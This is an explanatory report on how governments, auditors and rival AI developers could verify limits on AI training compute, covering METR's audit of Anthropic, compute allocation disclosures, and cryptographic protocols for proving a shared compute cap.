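*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* doubts that current prototypes for verifying inference would be enough to stop training, but proposes additions that could help. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a newly trained model before its owner could finish copying it to other servers. Another is to repeat enough of the output to reduce hidden communication to below 0.01% of capacity. The author thinks that any one of the additions would probably make training infeasible with today's algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it. That estimate assumes that AI does not greatly speed up the research,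 but governments are most likely to want a slowdown when it does. Frequent wiping is also a long way off, since wiping one rack took about 24 hours in a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. A model spends much of that training generating answers, which is inference, and the weight updates can happen elsewhere. A verifier could therefore confirm that a large cluster did only inference, even though it might have done most of the computation for training a new model. Limiting hidden communication matters partly because the answers have to leave the cluster before anyone can train on them. But a developer could send them out openly as ordinary traffic unless the agreement restricts who may receive them.

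The choice also depends on the rule that the developers adopt. Inference-only checks suit a complete pause in frontier training, and a developer could accept them without revealing how it trains. A ceiling on compute permits some training, so the verifier has to measure the runs themselves. Developers could combine the two approaches by confining their training to a few declared clusters, where they would accept replay or proofs of each run, and limiting all their other clusters to inference. The verifier would then need the resource-intensive checks only at the declared clusters.

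### What the United States and China might accept

Most of this research is about agreements between states, especially the United States and China. Official talks have so far concentrated on easier measures than verification. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported in September that the two governments had agreed to keep discussing AI safety and were considering a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. A government could send such notices without letting anyone into its data centres, but the other government would have to take its word for what had happened.

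The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the US government also use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. There may be time to do so before an agreement needs them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded in 2025 that verifying compliance with rules for AI development in data centres appeared possible within a few years, given serious effort. The report's assumptions about both the technology and the politics were deliberately pessimistic.

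On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers on what the US and China could do together. It draws on earlier cases of cooperation and recommends turning broad goals into specific, checkable claims. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Taps and power meters would most naturally belong to the infrastructure approach.

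Shih and colleagues describe these mechanisms as differing in maturity and present none of them as ready for both governments to accept. They expect that finding acceptable arrangements will require more research, testing and discussions with public authorities and industry. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust. For example, if engineers from both sides had designed and attacked the same gateway, neither government would have to rely on a device that the other had developed alone.

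Developers in the same country could start from easier assumptions, because they can enforce a contract in the same courts and Birch doesn't have to suppose that a government is helping Cedar cheat. An American and a Chinese developer would still have to allow for that possibility, so they would need the stricter designs even if their agreement were purely commercial.

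## Outside auditors who see everything and publish little

Developers could also let a human auditor check each company's secret records against what its data centres contain and publish only a short summary. Unlike the cryptographers' imaginary accountant, who only adds up the figures that developers hand over, an auditor can ask for the documents behind those figures. At Cedar, for instance, an auditor might have asked why the company was paying for electricity at a data centre that its report left out.

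### Reporting what the chips are doing

The most detailed recent proposals are for verified compute allocation disclosures, in which a company regularly reports how much of its compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and an outside auditor checks the figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) presents them as a first step towards pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. The disclosures would let a company prove, for example, that AI research took no more than 10% of its compute. Lifland would like the results to be public but doesn't consider that essential.

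Lifland thinks that only delaying training runs would work less well, because researchers would keep improving their algorithms in the meantime. The next permitted run could then use all the accumulated improvements at once and produce a sudden jump in capabilities. China might also steal the improvements, or they might spread to other developers. A cap on research compute would cover the exploratory experiments that lead to such improvements. The European Commission leaves those experiments out of its count of training compute.

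The auditor must establish that the computing it can observe follows the split the company reported, and that the company has no computing elsewhere. Lifland argues that nearly every rule on the pace of AI development depends on both, even one that never mentions compute. If developers agreed to wait three months before using a new model in their own research, an auditor would have to confirm that none of their internal jobs ran that model, including jobs on chips missing from company records.

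### From workload logs to percentages

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure on 17 November:

1. The company logs every job, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research, the log also lists the code, the datasets and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the results will feed into training.
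2. The company converts all the chip-hours into one unit, such as hours on an H100.
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they improve the capabilities of the company's models. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. The company also estimates how much of its compute stood idle.
4. The company publishes the percentages, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them.

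The conversion can change the result. Suppose Alder uses 10 million H100-hours to serve customers and 4 million hours on a newer chip for research. If an hour on the newer chip counts as 2.5 H100-hours, research takes 50% of Alder's compute. If it counts as 2, research takes 44%. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

They illustrate the result with a company that has no pacing rule to follow:

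| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle chips, including spares and downtime | 7% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |

Adding the last row to the first gives 66% for capabilities. In a second example, where the company is pacing, that share falls to 20% and serving customers takes 51%. The company's chips stay busy, but mostly with work that doesn't produce a stronger model.

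This kind of log can also separate answers generated for customers from those generated for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning answers count as capabilities research, but generating them produces the same power readings as serving customers.

The difficult part is deciding what improves capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition, and an honest company could disagree with an honest auditor. To let outsiders judge, the company would describe perhaps 30 of the projects that it had put in the non-capabilities group. It would pick them at random, in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute in that group really went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one such project appears in the sample is

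1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

If the share were 2%, the chance would be only 45%. Readers would also have to recognise the project from the company's description of it.

### An error of about 6%

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to get around it. A company might use outside computing that its log doesn't cover, or pass off capabilities research as something else. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They reached this figure by reasoning about how far stronger auditing could close such loopholes, not from completed audits. They also assume that companies would accept the additional measures.

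How much a 6% error matters depends on the rule. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a developer that reports using 20% for capabilities research might really use 26%, nearly a third more. Under a 10% cap, the true share could be 16%. The error is more serious for a ceiling on individual training runs. A developer with the equivalent of a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000 of them. At half of peak speed, those would perform about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter, more than twice California's threshold.

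Penalties for false reports might make the figures more reliable. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and moving to a channel with real liability, such as financial filings, as soon as possible. Executives could still lie, and staff could hide work from them. But chief executives and boards would probably check their own companies more carefully if they could be held liable for mistakes.

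Some figures of this kind are already public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measurements the company wants outside evaluators to monitor. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13–20 July, and AI-led research about 12%. One week's figures are weak evidence about the rest of the year, especially if a company can choose which week to report.

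Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, according to its filing to go public (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of this paid for research and development, and less than a third for serving customers. The filing gives this split in dollars rather than chip-hours, but securities law penalises false statements in such filings. The filing also describes about $800 billion in contracts for AI chips. An auditor could use contracts like these to check whether a company's list of its chips was complete.

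### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, carried out the closest thing so far to such an audit, though its purpose was to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

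According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR also saw the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not repeat the tests behind those scores.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in training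 compute had not caused the acceleration. It was much less confident in its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish.

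Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. The redactions therefore withheld evidence from the same companies that would need it under an agreement among rivals. OpenAI or Google could conclude from the published version that a competent outsider believes Anthropic is speeding up, and that more training compute is not the reason. Both facts are commercially useful, but neither company could use the estimate to enforce a limit. If a rule allowed at most a doubling of the earlier pace, an estimate of about 2 that might really be 1.3 or 3 would not show whether Anthropic had complied.

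They also learned nothing reliable about how Anthropic divides its compute. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety, the kind of information a compute allocation disclosure has to include. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

METR was more successful in comparing Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that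 catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The redactions have since become a political dispute. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason to withhold the material from the public but not from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Rival developers could likewise let a second auditor, approved by all of them, read in confidence what the first had to leave out.

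### Pacing proposals and voluntary audits

Calls for such checks grew after an open letter in July. Its signatories included over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They believed that companies were close to fully automating this research, that doing so would carry serious risks, and that governments should prepare the option of slowing down.

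IFP found empirical support for the first belief but considered the other two hard to measure. It proposes conditional pacing, in which companies would get incentives to move compute and staff to safety work or to applications of existing AI once automated research crossed a defined risk threshold. Disclosures of compute allocation could show whether they had done so. IFP also wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a verification consortium with industry, which would arrange for a fully verifiable data centre to be built.

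In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay at the centre of the antitrust lawsuit, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that each company first give a team of outside evaluators the same access as an employee (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

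Critics object to letting the industry supervise itself. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

METR's own position has also drawn criticism. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic to be independent, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

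The November assessment partly supports the criticism Gyges made in September. METR had only two and a half people's worth of staff time for the whole company, and Anthropic could cancel the compute check. One team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined a job offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It still criticised them and publicly questioned Anthropic's risk report, despite depending on the company.

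The White House has persuaded more companies to hire auditors. A September accord contained four commitments but no dates. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

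The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Compute does not appear in any of the dated commitments. If each company picks its own auditor and the auditors use different definitions, their findings will be hard to compare, even if every auditor is honest.

### How an auditor differs from an aggregator

| | Aggregator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns | Masked figures and their total | Every record that the company lets it see |
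| Who could expose a developer's secrets | Enough colluding participants, or both operators of a two-server system | One dishonest employee or a successful hacker |
| Who could distort the result | The aggregator, though commitments would reveal it; participants with false figures | The auditor, or a company that withholds evidence |
| How others can check the result | By checking the arithmetic | By repeating the audit |
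| Whether it can judge if the inputs are true | No | Yes, within the limits of its access |

An aggregator protects secrets better than auditors do because it never holds them in readable form. At METR's level of staffing, six developers would need the equivalent of about 15 full-time auditors, each of whom could take one developer's research ideas to a job at a rival. If one firm audited all six, a single break-in could expose every developer's secrets. Using separate firms would limit the damage, but they would need common definitions of a chip-hour and of capabilities research before anyone could add up their figures.

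Aggregators and auditors are also open to different kinds of pressure. Developers mainly have to stop an aggregator from colluding with participants, and they can choose the collusion threshold accordingly. An auditor needs the cooperation of the company it examines, so the company can influence even an honest auditor's result by refusing a request or redacting an answer. A contract among the developers could reduce this pressure if it fixed the auditor's access in advance and required all six to agree before withdrawing it. The developers could also pay auditors from a common fund, so that no auditor depended on one company for its income.

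An outside auditor is clearly better than a secure aggregator at checking whether inputs are true. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. An aggregator could have averaged their answers correctly and kept each one secret, but it would still have reported 12. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and, after looking at benchmarks and other records, estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about two.

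But METR relied on Anthropic for most of the records. An auditor in that position can notice when two documents disagree, though it would find a consistent set of false ones much harder to detect. For that it would need evidence from outside the company, such as chip sellers' delivery records or readings from the auditor's own power meters. Even then, it might miss a data centre that a developer had rented under another company's name, unless someone who knew about it was willing to talk.

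## A shared compute cap, worked through

Developers could have auditors check each company's figure against its records, and use a joint cryptographic protocol to combine the figures without showing them to anyone. In the earlier example, six developers share a limit of 30 units of training compute per quarter. Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm and Fir used 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1. They want to prove that they kept to the cap without publishing their total of 25 or their individual figures.

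No AI developers appear to have tried this, and there seems to be no published protocol for it, though the general idea is familiar. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size of training compute among the claims a verification system should cover without exposing proprietary information. An article in Lawfare argues that the US and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty through computations on private data. But Cankaya's design has one prover and one verifier, and the enclave trial that Trask and colleagues describe tested a model instead of adding up compute.

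An enclave could in principle do the whole count. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with open-source software, and both check its attestation before sending their balances. The enclave outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Six developers could use a similar program to check whether their figures add up to 30 or less. However, anyone who broke into the enclave could read all six figures and fake the answer. A cryptographic version avoids this risk but takes more steps.

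### From the record to the answer

1. Alder's checker, which could be an auditor or an attested meter, establishes from Alder's records that it used 8 units.
2. Alder publishes a Pedersen commitment to the 8, and the checker signs it.
3. Alder splits the 8 into six secret shares, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. It proves that the shares add up to the number in its commitment.
4. When everyone has done the same, the developers use the shares to calculate whether the total is within the cap. They open only the answer.
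5. They multiply the six commitments to get a commitment to the total, and jointly produce a zero-knowledge proof that the answer is right for that total.

Each developer also proves that its committed figure lies between 0 and 10. Without this proof, Cedar and a dishonest checker could commit to −7, which wrap-around arithmetic allows. That would hide Cedar's own 5 units and cancel 7 of the other developers' units.

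### Matching the input to the commitment

The third step prevents a developer from committing to one number and entering another. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents an efficient way to check this as part of Arc, a system for auditing machine learning inside MPC. An audit can take place long after training, and a company might by then have altered its data. Arc checks that the data entered in the audit are the data the company committed to earlier.

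The obvious method is to recompute the commitment inside MPC and compare it with the original. This is slow with a hash, because hash functions use many operations that take a long time on secret shares. Using a separate Pedersen commitment for each entry makes the comparison easier, but the parties then have to compute and store all of them.

Arc avoids recomputing the commitment. Suppose Alder commits to a log of three training runs that used 3, 4 and 1 units. It treats these entries as the coefficients of a polynomial,

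g(z) = 3z + 4z² + z³,

and publishes one short commitment to the whole polynomial. The check then works as follows:

1. Alder picks a random mask, say 500, commits to it, and enters it as secret shares along with the log.
2. The developers jointly draw a random number β, say 10.
3. Each developer multiplies its shares of the three entries by β, β² and β³, then adds them up together with its share of the mask. This takes no communication, because β is public. They open the result.
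4. Alder proves that its committed polynomial plus the mask has this value at β.

If Alder entered its real log, the result is 30 + 400 + 1,000 + 500 = 1,930, and Alder can prove it. If Alder entered 1, 1 and 1 to bring its total down to 3, the result is 1,610, which Alder can't prove. It can't change the mask to add the missing 320, because it committed to the mask before anyone knew β. The mask also keeps the opened number from revealing anything about the log.

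Two different polynomials with d coefficients each can agree at no more than d nonzero values of z. Arc draws β from a range of numbers about 76 digits long, so a false log has practically no chance of passing, even with a million entries.

Lycklama and colleagues compared Arc with a hash-based check and a Pedersen-based one. They trained models inside MPC on three machines with a fast local network, assuming semi-honest parties, and measured how much time each method added for checking the inputs and committing to the trained model.

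| Model | Training alone | Added by Arc | Added by hashing (SHA-3) | Added by Pedersen commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 weights | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
| 3.9 million weights | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| 85 million weights | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

Some of the larger numbers are extrapolated from shorter runs. In the team's experiments, Arc was up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives, and its records were up to a million times smaller. The record a customer has to keep for one prediction takes up 720 bytes with Arc, whatever the size of the model, compared with 11 gigabytes for the largest model with Pedersen commitments.

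Arc's advantage matters little if each developer enters a single figure, because the time the slower methods take grows with the number of entries. It matters more if developers commit to their complete logs, with an entry for every job, and the protocol adds up the entries. A developer could then no longer submit a total that differs from the sum of its log, whether by mistake or on purpose.

*SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer, faster way to check that data match a commitment. Its protocol lets a buyer assess a secret dataset before paying for it, and the check prevents the seller from swapping datasets in the meantime. The check took 2.09 milliseconds for a 32-megabyte dataset, compared with 119 seconds for an earlier check based on the hash function SHA-256. The seller proves outside the MPC that its data match the commitment, and the two parties convert the result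 into secret shares without further communication. The paper doesn't compare this check with Arc. The protocol is designed for two parties and a semi-honest dealer, who supplies random numbers and must not collude with either party, so six developers would have to adapt it.

### Proving the total together

The product of the six commitments is a commitment to 25. Dividing g^30 by that product gives a commitment to 30 − 25 = 5. The developers then have to prove that this hidden number lies between 0 and 31, which means it can be written in five binary digits. For 5, the digits are 00101. If the total were 33, the difference would be −3, which wraps round to a number dozens of digits long, and the developers could not produce the proof.

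Normally one prover knows the secret number, but here none of the developers knows the 5. Ozdemir and Boneh (2022), in *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs*, solve this by running the prover's algorithm as a multi-party computation. Each developer works on its shares of the digits, and the group opens only the finished proof. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the compute cap, a loan applicant's banks jointly prove that the applicant's assets exceed the applicant's debts by some threshold, without revealing the balances.

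Making a proof and running MPC are each thousands of times slower than the plain computation, so combining them naively could be millions of times slower. Ozdemir and Boneh found that for some proof systems, provers can do most of the work on secret shares with little overhead. Over a fast connection, a joint proof that withstands a malicious minority took about as long as an ordinary proof by one party. Withstanding malicious behavior by all but one of the provers doubled the time.

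*Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (Alghazwi, Bontekoe and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to data that the provers have already committed to. In a realistic application, its protocols were 18 to 55 times faster than Ozdemir and Boneh's and needed 0.2% of the communication. They include a joint version of Bulletproofs, a proof system that works with Pedersen-like commitments and efficiently proves that a number lies in a range.

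The developers also need a way to prove that their total exceeds the cap. Otherwise, if a proof of compliance failed, they couldn't tell whether the total was over the cap, a technical fault had occurred, or a developer had sabotaged the proof. They can subtract 31 from the total and prove that the result lies between 0 and 31. For a total of 33, the result would be 2.

Checking every input before opening the answer shows whose input is wrong and stops colluders from using false inputs to narrow down a rival's figure. In principle the joint proof alone would catch a false answer, because it would fail if Alder entered a number other than the one in its published commitment. But the developers would already have opened the answer by then, and colluders could use it to learn about the rival's figure even though the proof failed.

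### How many would have to collude

| Stage | Who learns what | Who could break secrecy | Who could make a false answer pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the record | A human auditor learns the figure; a working meter reveals it to nobody | One dishonest auditor, or someone who breaks into the meter | A developer that deceives its checker or colludes with it |
| Publishing the commitment | Nobody learns the figure | Nobody | Nobody |
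| Entering the shares | Nobody learns the figure | Not even all five rivals together | Nobody, because the check exposes a mismatch |
| Answer and joint proof | Everyone learns whether the total is within the cap | Five colluding rivals learn only what the answer implies | Nobody, even if all six collude |

Even if all six developers collude, they can't prove a false answer, because a sound proof system doesn't depend on any prover being honest. A regulator can therefore check the proof without trusting any of them. This holds only if nobody knows which power of g equals h, so the developers should derive both numbers from a public phrase instead of choosing them. Some proof systems, though not Bulletproofs, also require someone to create a secret number and then destroy it. If the six developers created it together, they could keep it and forge proofs.

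Protection against five colluders requires a protocol designed for that many. Faster protocols are secure only if most participants are honest, so three colluders among the six developers could be enough to read the other figures. The stricter protocol takes twice as long to run, but that hardly matters for a calculation this small, so it is the better choice.

The stricter protocols protect each shared number with a tag. Suppose the developers hold shares of three numbers: Alder's 8, a secret key of 7, and the tag, 7 × 8 = 56. Colluders can lower the 8 to 3 by changing their own shares. To go unnoticed, they would also have to lower the tag by 7 × 5 = 35, but they don't know the key, and they would have almost no chance of guessing a 64-bit one.

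A protocol can also have different thresholds for secrecy and correctness. Jutla, Manohar and Roy (2025) present one that keeps inputs secret as long as fewer than a third of the parties are malicious, and gives correct results as long as fewer than half are. With six developers, it can tolerate one malicious party before secrecy is at risk and two before correctness is. It suits elections and auctions, where certifying the right outcome matters most, better than it suits rivals who mainly want to protect their secrets.

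### Alder enters 3 instead of 8

In the next quarter Alder again uses 8 units, but the others' use grows to 9, 7, 4, 3 and 2, and the total is 33. If Alder could report 3 instead of 8, the total would appear to be 28 and the answer would wrongly be "yes".

If Alder tries this by committing to 8 and entering shares of 3, the input check fails and everyone sees that the mismatch is Alder's. If it commits to 3 although its checker found 8, the checker won't sign. The other developers must require this signature, because without it the protocol would accept a commitment to any number in the range. In *Compute, but Verify*, Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) study MPC on inputs that a trusted authority has signed.

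The last possibility is a hidden data centre, like Cedar's in the first example. If Alder did 5 units of training there, the checker signs a commitment to 3, and the group publishes a valid proof of a false claim.

The commitment is still useful if evidence turns up later. Ozdemir and Boneh discuss hospitals that commit to a list of all the services they provided and then jointly publish statistics. An investigator can demand to see a disputed entry, and a hospital that refuses can face a penalty. Patients can also ask for proof that the list includes their own treatment. Similarly, a cloud company that had rented 5 units of compute to Alder could ask for proof that its contract was in Alder's committed log. Alder would have to commit to the log itself, because a commitment to the total alone has no entries to look up. The cloud company's check also wouldn't help if Alder owned the hidden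 data centre.

### One developer refuses to finish

With six-way secret sharing, the calculation needs all six developers, so any of them can stop it, even after learning the answer. If Alder is the last to send its share of the answer, it already has the other five and knows that the answer is "no". It can then withhold its share and claim that its connection failed.

Most practical MPC protocols let a participant stop the protocol early, a property known as security with abort. For audits, Lycklama and colleagues require more: if someone stops the protocol, the others must learn who it was. Otherwise a company could block an audit without consequences. Protocols that identify the culprit are slower, so Arc first runs a fast one and switches only if that fails. Because the inputs are committed, nobody can change them between attempts. Stopping the first attempt would therefore gain Alder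 only time, and the second would expose it. But the proof of who stopped the protocol convinces only the participants. Convincing outsiders would add too much overhead, according to Lycklama and colleagues, so the developers should have an observer take part if they want a regulator to know.

Knowing who refused still doesn't produce an answer. One solution is to let the servers finish without that developer. *SCIF* (Su, Bangalore and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which participants send one message each and can't prevent the servers from finishing. Both this guarantee and secrecy hold as long as fewer than a third of the servers are malicious, so with six servers the protocol tolerates one. In general, any group of servers that can finish without Alder's help holds enough shares to work out Alder's figure, and six rivals who run one server each may not accept that.

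The group could instead set by contract what happens when a developer refuses. Counting an absent developer at the maximum of 10 would let it sabotage its rivals. In the first quarter, the other five used 24, so Fir could have turned a "yes" into a "no" by staying away, forcing all its larger rivals to slow down. Penalizing only the developer that refuses avoids this problem.

### The answer is no, but nobody knows who is over

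If everyone reports honestly in the second quarter, the total is 33 and the protocol correctly outputs "no". All six developers can truthfully say that they never agreed to an individual limit.

Opening the commitments wouldn't settle who is responsible for the excess. Alder used almost as much compute as anyone, but its use didn't grow. Birch added the most, going from 6 to 9. Fir grew fastest proportionally, from 1 to 2. Each of these facts could support a different verdict, and the cap has no rule for choosing among them. The developers therefore have to agree in advance on how to assign an excess, who gets to see the opened figures, and what happens to a developer that refuses to open its commitment. Once the answer is "no", any developer that expects the blame has a reason to block any procedure. Opening the figures to one arbitrator would at least keep them from the other developers.

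If each developer has its own public limit instead of a shared cap, it can prove independently that its committed figure is below that limit, and the group doesn't need a joint calculation. But public limits reveal roughly how large each developer is.

The limits could also stay secret. At the start of the quarter, each developer would commit to a budget, and the group would jointly prove that the six budgets add up to no more than 30. At the end of the quarter, each developer would divide its budget commitment by its compute commitment, which gives a commitment to its budget minus its compute, and prove that this difference isn't negative.

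| Developer | Secret budget | Compute used | Difference | Can prove compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9 | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Birch | 7 | 9 | −2 | No |
| Cedar | 6 | 7 | −1 | No |
| Dogwood | 4 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Elm | 2 | 3 | −1 | No |
| Fir | 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |

The group now knows that Birch, Cedar and Elm exceeded their budgets, but not by how much. Developers could transfer unused budget if the rules allowed it. For example, Alder could give its spare unit to Cedar, and the two would prove that their combined budget hadn't changed. If the budgets add up to more than 30 at the start, nobody has yet broken the rule, so the developers can revise their plans. They should limit the number of attempts, because each one reveals a little more about the budgets.

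### What the sum costs

Adding six numbers takes very little computing. In a test of Su and colleagues' protocol with 500 participants, each contributing 10,000 numbers, every participant needed less than 10 seconds and the servers less than 40. The joint comparison and proof require more messages, but for six numbers they should take seconds or minutes. Even if the calculation took a full hour, renting six machines at $5 an hour each would cost the developers $30.

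Checking a single $100 million training run with zero-knowledge proofs would add an estimated 2–10% to its cost. That is $2–10 million, or roughly 70,000 to 330,000 times the cost of the count. Using auditors would cost less. At METR's level of staffing at Anthropic, auditing six developers would take a total of 15 people eleven weeks. If each is paid $200,000 a year, that costs about $630,000, or 21,000 times as much as the count.
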